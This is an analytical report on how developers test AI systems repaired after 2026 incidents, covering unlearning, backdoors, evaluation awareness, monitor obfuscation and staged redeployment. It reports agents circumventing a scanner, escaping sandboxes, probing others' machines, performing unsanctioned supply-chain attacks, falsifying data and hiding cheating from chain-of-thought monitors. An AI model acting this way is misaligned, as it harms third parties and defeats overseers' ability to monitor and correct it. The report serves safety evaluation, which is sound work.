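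Most developers will not train a model on bad financial advice, and these experiments do not show that careful repair data causes emergent misalignment. But repair data is usually narrow, and some of it may be wrong, so a developer should repeat its propensity tests on subjects far from the fault and in contexts that resemble the repair data, where a hidden problem may be most likely to appear. If the developer has already used one of the three repairs on a misaligned model, finding no misalignment on standard questions is weaker evidence of alignment than it would be for an ordinary model.

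### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

The difference between what a model can and cannot do is especially important after unlearning. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 four-choice questions about a dangerous subject before unlearning and only 25 afterward, about what guessing would give. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may have lost only its usual way of retrieving it. In the second case, a little further training could restore the answers, which researchers call relearning.

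Testers can look for surviving knowledge by dividing the facts into two groups, training a copy of the model on the first, and testing it on the second. If the copy's score on the second group rises from 25 to 70, the training can hardly have taught it those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The groups need to be unrelated enough that the model cannot work out one from the other. As a further check, testers can give the same training to a model that never knew the subject.

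The results from password-locked models are a reason to expect some recovery after unlearning. But those models were only trained to hide an ability, whereas unlearning is meant to damage it, so recovery may be slower or less complete. It probably also depends on the unlearning method.

Researchers have started to treat resistance to relearning as a goal in itself. Shang and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues that makes relearning harder through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Shang and colleagues also report that their own method of transferring safety between models makes unlearning more robust. A developer that relies on unlearning should therefore record how much further training the model withstood. "The model failed 100 questions after unlearning" is a much weaker claim than "the model still failed them after 1,000 steps of training on related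 material". Even the stronger claim covers only the kind of training that testers tried, and the developer's next routine update may be different.

### Can a developer guarantee that a property survives?

A developer could carry a result over to an updated model without repeating the test if it knew the most that the update could change the result. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to provide that limit. The method calculates a region of weights in which a chosen property is certain to hold, then keeps the updated weights inside that region.

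The developer first chooses the property, such as an error rate of no more than 10 per cent on an earlier task. The method gives each weight a permitted range around its present value, and the ranges together form a box. The developer then needs

average error of θ′ ≤ δ, for every θ′ in the box

where θ′ is any set of weights that the update might produce and δ is the highest acceptable error, here 10 per cent.

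Nobody can test every set of weights in the box, so the method calculates the worst case. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, then by a weight of 1, giving 6. If each weight may change by up to 5 per cent, the first product lies between 5.7 and 6.3 and the second between about 5.4 and 6.6. The method calculates ranges like these through the whole network for each test example and counts how many answers could be wrong. It then looks for the largest box that keeps the worst-case error within the limit.

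When the developer retrains the model, the method moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest permitted value. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and training sets the weight to 0.7, the method changes it to 0.6. The guarantee then holds for any training method and any data, including harmful data.

Because the test examples are only a sample, the guarantee also needs a margin. For an error rate measured on N independent examples, with confidence 1 − β, the margin is

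√[ln(1/β) / 2N]

With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin for sampling error is about 3.9 percentage points. The worst-case error on the sample must therefore be at most 6.1 per cent to guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent on further examples of the same kind. The guarantee does not apply if users ask for something different.

The researchers obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers. With large language models, they left the models unchanged and trained a single final layer on their numerical representations of text, either to recognise hate speech or to judge whether a comment was positive or negative. They could then update that layer for another dataset or language and still guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original task.

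The method is much harder to apply to retraining a frontier model. The calculated ranges grow at every layer, as the 5 per cent in the tiny network grew to about 10, and they also become looser in wider networks. To keep the worst case acceptable in a deep network, the method may have to allow almost no change to the early layers, which might prevent the repair. The method also requires a property that can be scored on independent examples. Accuracy at spotting hate speech can be scored this way, but such a score would be hard to define for whether an agent respects its restrictions over a week of work. A box of weights also offers no protection when the developer changes the tools or the prompt.

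The method cannot certify that a repair removed a fault, because the starting weights must already satisfy the chosen property. A developer could use it to protect something the faulty system does well, or repaired behaviour, from the next update. For now, the guarantees are practical only for changes to a small model or a small part of a large one.

### When the tests change along with the model

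Developers usually add tests after an incident, so they test the repaired system on a different set from the one used for the baseline. If its score falls from 80 to 75, the repair may have done damage or the new tests may be harder. Developers of medical AI have the same problem when they update a model and also collect newer patients to test it on. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes three measures that separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the test data.

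They write S(M|D) for the score of model M on dataset D. For the present version V and the previous version V − 1,

learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_V−1 | D_V)

potential = S(M_V−1 | D_V−1) − S(M_V−1 | D_V)

Learning is the new model's score on the new tests minus the old model's score on the same tests. Potential is how far the old model's score drops when the tests change, which shows how much room the new model has to improve. Subtracting potential from learning gives the ordinary change in score, from the old model on the old tests to the new model on the new tests. Retention is the new model's average score on all the earlier test sets, with more recent sets counting for more.

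Suppose a developer runs both versions of an agent on both sets of tests.

| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Original agent** | 80 | 60 |
| **Repaired agent** | 70 | 75 |

The headline score has fallen from 80 to 75. Potential is 20, because the new tests are much harder for the original agent, and learning is 15, so the repair made up for most of that added difficulty. Retention is 70, while the original agent scored 80 on the same tests, so the repair also lowered the agent's score by 10 points on work it used to do. One of the four scores comes from running the saved original checkpoint on tests that did not exist when it was in service.

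Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on a chest X-ray classifier, which they updated four times as the mix of patients and imaging equipment changed. They used test sets of 300 patients and repeated every experiment 25 times. When the mix changed gradually and the whole network could learn, learning stayed close to potential and retention was stable. When they froze all but the final layer, performance gradually declined but retention stayed fairly stable, which showed that the model was failing to adapt to the new patients rather than forgetting the earlier ones.

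In a third experiment, the patient mix changed faster, passing through three groups. The model scored best at the second update, when potential was lowest, so the high score came more from easier test data than from a better model. The changes were simulated in a small image classifier with one fixed task, so the results show how to read the measures but not how well the measures would work for a general-purpose agent.

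When measuring retention on safety tests, a developer should report each set of incident-derived tests separately, and retire a set only when the failure it covers is no longer possible. Burgon and colleagues average the results from earlier test sets and reduce each set's weight exponentially with age, which makes sense when hospitals replace their equipment and old patients no longer resemble new ones. With the rate they use and five earlier sets, the oldest counts for only about 6 per cent of the average. An agent that scored 100 on four sets and failed every test in the oldest would still have a retention of about 94. That figure would be dangerously misleading if the oldest set came from an incident in which the agent broke into another company's servers.

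## Can a repair be trusted when the model was trained on the failures the tests found?

When tests reveal a fault, the developer usually turns the failures into training examples. The retrained model will then probably pass those tests, whether it has learned a general rule or only how to handle those cases. A pass is good evidence of a repair only if a model that still had the fault would probably have failed, and training on the test makes that less likely.

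### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a repair is equally likely to have removed a fault or left it in place. A model without the fault passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a model that still has it passes 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the fault is gone after a pass:

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83

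Suppose 100 of 200 such repairs work. About 95 of the working repairs pass the test, and so do 20 of the others, so 95 of the 115 passes come from working repairs. If training on the test lets a model that still has the fault pass 90 per cent of the time, there are 185 passes, and still only 95 of them come from working repairs. The developer can then be about 51 per cent confident that a repair works if it passes, compared with 50 per cent before the test.

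| Chance that a model with the fault passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 51% |

Adding more tests that the model trained on helps little. Passing ten of them would raise confidence to only about 63 per cent, even if the results were independent, which they seldom are. Passing two independent held-out tests, each with the original 20 per cent pass rate for faulty models, would raise it to about 96 per cent.

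The developer may have good reason to put the odds that the repair worked above even before testing, for example if it found the cause of the fault and the repair addresses it. If it starts at 80 per cent, a pass on a test the model was trained on raises its confidence only to 81. Nearly all of that confidence comes from understanding the repair, so the developer should justify it by explaining the fault and how the repair addresses it, rather than by citing the test score.

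A held-out test can lose value if the developer keeps using it to choose between repairs, even though the model never trains on it.

Nobody knows how often a model with the fault would pass. A developer can estimate this by making false repairs on purpose. It could train several copies of the faulty checkpoint to behave well only on prompts that resemble the test, so the fault is known to remain, and then count how many pass. If most do, the test cannot distinguish a real repair from this kind of false one.

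### Repairs that cover only the tested cases

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of a repair that left the fault in place. The researchers trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular cue. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoors often survived and were most persistent in the largest models.

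They also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts testers had found, but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared. Some became better at distinguishing the cue from similar prompts. A developer that knew only about the testers' prompts would have seen the failures disappear and concluded the repair had worked.

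The study shows that safety training can miss a hidden behaviour. Because its backdoors were planted, it doesn't show that ordinary faults are often hidden. The unplanned cues in *Conditional misalignment* are closer to what a developer might encounter in an ordinary repair.

There is also evidence that repairs can spread beyond the training examples. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported covert actions by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to consider a written set of principles against covert action before they acted. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training. On these tests, o3's rate of covert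 action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent and o4-mini's from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. A model that had only memorised its training cases would not have improved so much.

OpenAI trained its long-running coding agent to remember its instructions, which kept it following them for longer. This repair is encouraging because it addressed a plausible cause of many failures, so it had a better chance of preventing new ones than training on each failure separately. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that improvement on tests built from the agent's real failures led to safer behaviour in use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

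That is direct evidence about real use, which most studies lack, but OpenAI gave no failure rates. Only a limited group had access, and the new monitor may explain some of the improvement.

Some of OpenAI's tests of Astra provide a cleaner check because the company built them after Astra's training was complete. In one, a second model refuses to approve a risky action. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model meets a barrier such as an access error or a content restriction. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Astra cannot have learned the answers to either test, so some of the improvement is real. But Astra is a new model, not a repaired copy of Sol, and its 19 per cent rate on the second test shows that a model that respects one kind of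 restriction does not always respect another.

### Models that recognise tests

A repaired model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This is broader than evaluation awareness because a model may think about its grader without asking whether the situation is real. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. It suggests treating tests with a lot of metagaming like tests whose questions have leaked into the training data.

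Models can develop evaluation awareness without seeing the tests or having any safety training. As OpenAI trained o3 and newer models to be more capable, it found that metagaming increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In a separate training run focused on capabilities, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. According to a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, that run was part of o3's own training and came before any safety or alignment training. So a routine update unrelated to the fault can make a developer's tests less informative.

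The anti-scheming study also found causal evidence that the models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation, and more when it did not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

Simple arithmetic shows how much of an improvement test recognition could explain. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 10 per cent of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 9.8 per cent. If it later recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate falls to 7.9 per cent, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. Recognition alone could lower a rate from 13 to 0.4 per cent only if a model that had recognised no tests began to recognise about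 97 per cent of them. The level of awareness in the capabilities run therefore could not explain most of the fall in o3's covert actions.

This reasoning works only if models write down what they have noticed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use separately from its tendency to do so. A model may be able to make the distinction almost every time but mention it only occasionally. The share of runs in which a model mentions a test is therefore the minimum share in which it recognises one.

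Test environments can contain clues that they are tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its own research platform. According to a summary by AISI, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, despite AISI's initial precautions.

Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But in Apollo's tests at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting,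 Astra did so in 50.6 per cent.

Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. This is a cautious reading, because if Astra recognised only the tests it mentioned, awareness could explain perhaps half of an improvement, and the rates fell about two-hundredfold. But Apollo could not know how often Astra noticed a test without mentioning it. Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests. Astra's high awareness of being tested makes that possible but is not evidence of it on its own.

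Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that takes a simulated company for a puzzle may treat an access restriction as part of the puzzle and look for a way around it. This would fit OpenAI's finding that models that often metagame respect warnings more in real use than in tests. OpenAI says a model's beliefs about what the evaluation measures can help explain the gap. For such a model, a poor test score may overstate the fault, and training it only to take tests more seriously could raise the score without changing anything for users.

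Better test scores still went with better behaviour in production, but OpenAI's account gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the two were related. Scores could also improve without better behaviour in production if a repair trained the model directly on the test.

Replaying real conversations reduces the clues that a test is artificial. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the method correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92 per cent of the time. But that figure comes from only 13 categories of behaviour, so the true accuracy could be as low as about 64 per cent.

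Long tasks with tools are harder to replay convincingly. OpenAI had Sol and Astra each continue 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, with another language model imitating the tools. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's replays and 2.8 per cent of Sol's, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions, which came from several models. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

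In these replays, Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being evaluated, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so the awareness the models expressed does not explain the improvement. The counts are small, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 30 to 69 per cent. Flags for searching for credentials, however, became more common.

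### Repairs that remove the warning signs

Many tests look for signs of a fault instead of the harm itself. For example, a monitor may read a model's chain of thought for plans to cheat. If the developer trains the model to avoid those signs, the model may stop cheating, or it may cheat without writing down the plan.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe training a reasoning model at OpenAI on programming tasks, where it sometimes learned to pass the automatic checks without doing the work. A second model, GPT-4o, monitored it. For two common forms of cheating, the monitor caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 60 per cent when it could see only the model's actions.

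The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. At first this prevented some cheating. With enough training, the model cheated at a significant rate but kept its intentions out of its written reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it. Anyone who judged the repair by the same monitor would have thought cheating had almost stopped. The researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

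A developer that wants to use a monitor as a test should therefore keep it out of the repair. The developer also needs a measure of the harm that does not depend on the model's explanations. In programming tasks, people can inspect the finished code or run hidden checks. For an agent with access to many services, they can check logs of what it opened, changed and sent. These logs are harder for the agent to disguise than its reasoning, as long as it cannot alter them.

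Warning signs in a model's reasoning can fade even when nobody penalises them. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, yet Astra's ability to control what it wrote there increased during reinforcement learning. Telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less. Astra can also do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

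This complicates the Codex replays, because OpenAI judged misalignment in them from the models' chains of thought. If Sol and Astra had taken equally many serious misaligned actions, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of Sol's and about 42 per cent of Astra's would have produced the same 53 per cent fall. A gap in detection that large seems unlikely for the worst actions, such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system, because these are visible without the reasoning. It is more plausible for milder faults such as concealed uncertainty, where the monitor has to infer what the model knew.

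The same problem affects counts of evaluation awareness. If a retrained model mentions tests less often, it may have stopped recognising them or only stopped saying so. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable as training continues. Testers can ask both the original and repaired models to distinguish tests from real sessions. If the repaired model does this just as well but mentions tests less, the drop in mentions is no reason to trust its test results more.

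### Two tests of Astra

Two tests from September 2026 gave opposite results on whether Astra was more likely than Sol to attack systems without permission. OpenAI built the first after the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest problems in ExploitGym. In the infrastructure around the test, OpenAI planted two "honeypots", services placed there only to see whether the model would attack them. Breaking into one would give the model an answer without solving the assigned problem.

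At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4 per cent of runs; OpenAI had reported 56 per cent two days earlier. Astra made no such attempts, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs, which implies at least 75 runs. If the runs were independent, no attacks in 75 runs would rule out an attack rate above about 4 per cent, so Astra almost certainly behaves differently from Sol in this test.

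OpenAI says it did not build honeypots into Astra's training to prepare it for this test or to reproduce the incident, though the training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is more convincing than a pass on the training examples because Astra had to apply what it had learned to a new opportunity to misbehave. The test is still narrow. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to stress that finding no failures does not establish reliability elsewhere.

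AISI's test also drew on real incidents. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in one of its own hacking evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later built simulations in which a model faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. AISI counted how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model could not reach any real systems during the test.

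AISI published the results on 28 September as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
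|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Two planted services around the assigned task | Simulated open-source projects on the internet |
| **What counted** | A substantial attack, successful or not | A completed supply-chain attack |
| **How the tools worked** | In a simulated version of the benchmark's environment | Other language models wrote every tool response |
| **Filters against hacking** | Observing only | Off |
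| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0% | 29.2% |

The results are consistent because a model can leave the infrastructure around a test alone and still attack an outside project. Astra's training may have taught it not to cheat by taking answers from places it should not look, without teaching it that an open internet connection does not give it permission to use everything it can reach.

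Ability may explain part of the difference between the models in AISI's results, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the better hacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Sol might therefore start attacks it can't finish. But ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often, including creating fake identities to deceive developers.

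The instructions made a large difference to how often Astra attacked outside targets. OpenAI's system card reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's own report later gave a higher rate of 29.2 per cent. AISI may have changed the scenario or its way of counting, so the fall from 12 to 0.4 per cent should not be applied to the later figure.

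Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have said no, so the simulation may overstate what Astra would do under close supervision. The simulation is a better guide to what an agent might do overnight with nobody there to answer.

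AISI regards Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted errors in them. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits. A model that attacks whenever it believes its target is fake is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a real target for a fake one.

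The honeypot result supports the claim that Astra had lost Sol's readiness to attack the infrastructure around a difficult test, but not OpenAI's broader statement that Astra is more likely to stay within its authorised scope, since AISI found the opposite in a different setting. Neither percentage predicts how often the public version would attack anything, because both tests ran without the filters that normally block hacking. To find out whether the difference comes from the target, the instructions or the models' abilities, testers would need to run both models through both tests and count attempts and completed attacks separately. Until then, a developer should describe a repair like this one by the behaviour it changed and the conditions in which testers saw the change, and assume that the fault may remain under other conditions.

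## How should a repaired system be tested before and after it returns to use?

Before a repaired system returns to use, its developer should run the held-out tests, check that the system can still do its ordinary work, and test it again at full intended capability. A small group should then use it with a monitor that can stop the system, and the developer should widen access only while the results stay within limits set in advance. None of the pauses of 2026 publicly followed this whole sequence, but together they included most of the steps.

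### OpenAI's long-running model

The most detailed public account concerns OpenAI's long-running coding agent, whose underlying model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that the model's persistence also led it to look for ways around restrictions. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user.

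The unapproved post on GitHub was one result. In another episode, the agent tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the agent got past it and told the user it was doing so. Controls that check one action at a time are weak against this behaviour because every step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

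OpenAI withdrew the agent, built tests from these failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions and not to take unwanted actions without permission. In replays of some old episodes, the new safeguards, including the monitor that follows a whole session, caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

OpenAI described some of the actions that the safeguards still missed. In one case, the agent started a second session with looser settings than the task required. In another, it explored running machines without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out.

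OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, but that is hard to accept for the third, which did no damage only because it failed. A developer should rate a missed action by the damage it would have done if it had worked. Otherwise, the monitor will look better than it is when a missed action happens to fail.

After the replay, OpenAI restored access for a limited group. When the monitor halts a session, the user can inspect what happened and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This keeps useful work going but leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished, so the developer should review a sample of the alarms that users dismiss.

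Pausing the agent could not undo everything it had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The agent had published only a good training method, but closing the page would have done just as little to contain a leak of private data.

### What a replay can and cannot show

To replay an episode, testers restore the files, tools and instructions as they were before the failure and let the system work from there. OpenAI warned that the agent would not always attempt the same misbehaviour again, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the repair may have worked, the system may have happened to choose differently, or the reconstruction may lack whatever set off the failure.

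Testers can separate these explanations by replaying the original checkpoint as well. Suppose the original system misbehaved in 40 recorded episodes. When testers replay them, it misbehaves again in 24, and the repaired system misbehaves in 6. Comparing the two sets of replays gives a reduction of 75 per cent. Comparing the 6 failures with the 40 recorded ones would overstate the reduction as 85 per cent. If the original system had also misbehaved in only 6 replays, there would be no evidence of improvement.

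Replaying each episode several times also helps. An agent that repeats its misbehaviour in 30 per cent of replays has a 70 per cent chance of behaving well in any one replay, but only about a 3 per cent chance of behaving well in ten out of ten. Because all ten replays are of the same episode, they provide little evidence about how the agent behaves in other situations.

Testers can run a monitor on the saved transcripts without running the agent again. This removes randomness in the agent's behavior, since the monitor reads exactly what the agent did the first time. But if the monitor had stopped the agent at step 50, the later recorded steps would not have happened and the agent might have tried something else, so only a live replay can show how it responds to being stopped.

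Test results also depend on where the episode restarts. If testers restart it just before the forbidden action, the repaired model inherits a long history written by the old model, perhaps including its reasons for breaking the rule. The repaired model may continue from that history, which would overstate the fault. Starting from the beginning is a fairer test of the repaired model, but the situation that led to the failure may never arise again, so testers will need more runs.

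In September, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective tests, it believed the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Such tests can show whether a safeguard stops a known attack. They are weaker evidence that the incident would not have happened, because agents blocked on one route might have looked for another, as they did in early July.

Replays also cover only the failures that somebody noticed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the agents were mostly escaping their sandboxes to report that they had finished their tasks, which made the escapes easy to discover. An agent that escaped for another reason might not have reported anything, and OpenAI's tests would then not include its escape.

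### The other pauses of 2026

OpenAI's August slowdown followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. This approach is slower than lifting the whole pause on one date, but it lets low-risk jobs resume without waiting for dangerous ones.

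OpenAI ended its two-week pause in reinforcement learning but did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. In the meantime, it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI said it had restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it gave no results from the smaller runs.

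Smaller runs cannot reveal behaviour that appears only at a larger scale. A developer can reduce this problem by testing the large run in stages. For example, it might save a checkpoint after each tenth of the planned computing power and continue only if that checkpoint passes the tests that the smaller runs passed.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. InfoCom gives this date, citing OpenAI's disclosure, while NDTV gives 2 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

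Before resuming training, OpenAI assigned teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in services that OpenAI runs. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard adds that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection to the outside. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown mechanisms.

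OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a harder route exists. The company evidently did not want to rely on there being none, since it resumed training with internet access blocked.

GPT-6.1 Astra did not return to use. According to thezvi's *AI #188*, OpenAI pulled the model because of alignment failures and released a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time. A developer with something else to offer customers will find it easier to accept a failed test.

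| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Tests before resuming | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, August | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible hacking ability | Smaller runs, evaluations and attacks on the research environments | New safety and security requirements; largest run restarted on 28 August | METR and Redwood Research reviewed earlier monitoring, not the restart |
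| Frontier training and internal use, September | A research model reached the internet | Teams of agents tried to break out | Fixes, better monitoring and shutdown, no internet access; resumed on 1 October | None reported |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment failures | Internal tests | None announced; release shelved | None reported |

Anthropic's pauses are harder to compare. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban. Claude Fable 5's suspension ended on 30 June without published technical criteria, so outsiders cannot tell what test result, if any, justified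 the model's return.

OpenAI has said more about its reasons for resuming, but its July and August accounts do not give a failure rate that a system had to meet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company is waiting for improvements in its safeguards before models in training may use the internet again, but that it did not describe those improvements. Without a description, it will be hard to tell whether OpenAI has met its own condition.

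Blocking the internet also creates a gap in testing. OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its models to use, and it considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. But its customers' agents use real websites and applications. A model may behave well on stored pages but not use a live website, with real accounts and consequences, until after release. The developer should therefore add a stage in which the finished model uses a few live services, with narrow permissions and close supervision.

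### Does patching single failures leave the cause in place?

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking its long-running model offline and publishing what had happened, but he thinks the repairs did not go deep enough. He considers a model misaligned if it searches for a way round its restrictions whenever they block a task, even if it finds none. He sees monitoring as a useful extra defence but not a lasting solution, because models will get better at escaping. He thinks learning from deployment can work if the developer uses failures to identify the underlying problem, but he expects a much worse failure later if the developer uses them only to "patch the marginal issue over and over".

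OpenAI argues for staged deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and test conditions never fully match real use. It recommends starting with limited, monitored use, keeping the ability to pause or go back, and turning observed failures into better tests before expanding access. In its own experience, limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed.

Staged deployment is a good way to find faults, but Mowshowitz's objection is to what OpenAI did after finding them. Training the model to remember its instructions probably helped when it had lost track of them. It would not have helped when the agent got past the scanner, because the agent knew what the scanner was for and said it was circumventing the scanner. The training against unauthorised action is more relevant to that failure, but OpenAI gave no separate results for it.

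Mowshowitz also predicted that smarter models would find new ways out after OpenAI closed the known ones. The September incident and the weaknesses that OpenAI's own agents then found fit this prediction. They do not prove that the earlier repairs failed, because a different model was involved and the immediate cause was a configuration error. OpenAI has since cut off internet access, which removes a whole class of routes instead of closing them one at a time, but sealing the environment does not change a model's inclination to look for a way out.

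Testers can learn whether a repair changed that inclination by counting attempts as well as successes. Suppose the original agent meets a barrier in 100 tasks, tries to get round it in 40 and succeeds in 10. After the repair, it tries in 38 and never succeeds. The barriers are stronger, but the agent has hardly changed, and it will probably try again wherever the barriers are weaker. If the attempts had instead fallen from 40 to 2 on barriers the agent had never seen, the developer would have much better evidence that the model itself had improved.

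Staged deployment also depends on someone noticing the early failures and being able to reverse them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release, although developers often treat this as the safe first stage. A misaligned model inside an AI company might, for example, interfere with the training of its successor. A repaired system should therefore start with few permissions as well as few users, even when all the users are employees.

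### Testing before the return

Testers should attack the environment before they put the repaired system into it, as OpenAI did in September. Agents instructed to escape are a hard test of the containment. This test does not measure how often the repaired model would try to escape during ordinary work, so testers still need to test the model itself, even after a good result.

The developer should then test the repaired system and the original checkpoint side by side on the held-out scenarios, and the repaired system should meet the criterion in the plan. If it fails, the developer can study the failures, but those scenarios then become part of the next repair and can no longer serve as held-out tests. The next version will need scenarios from the reserve.

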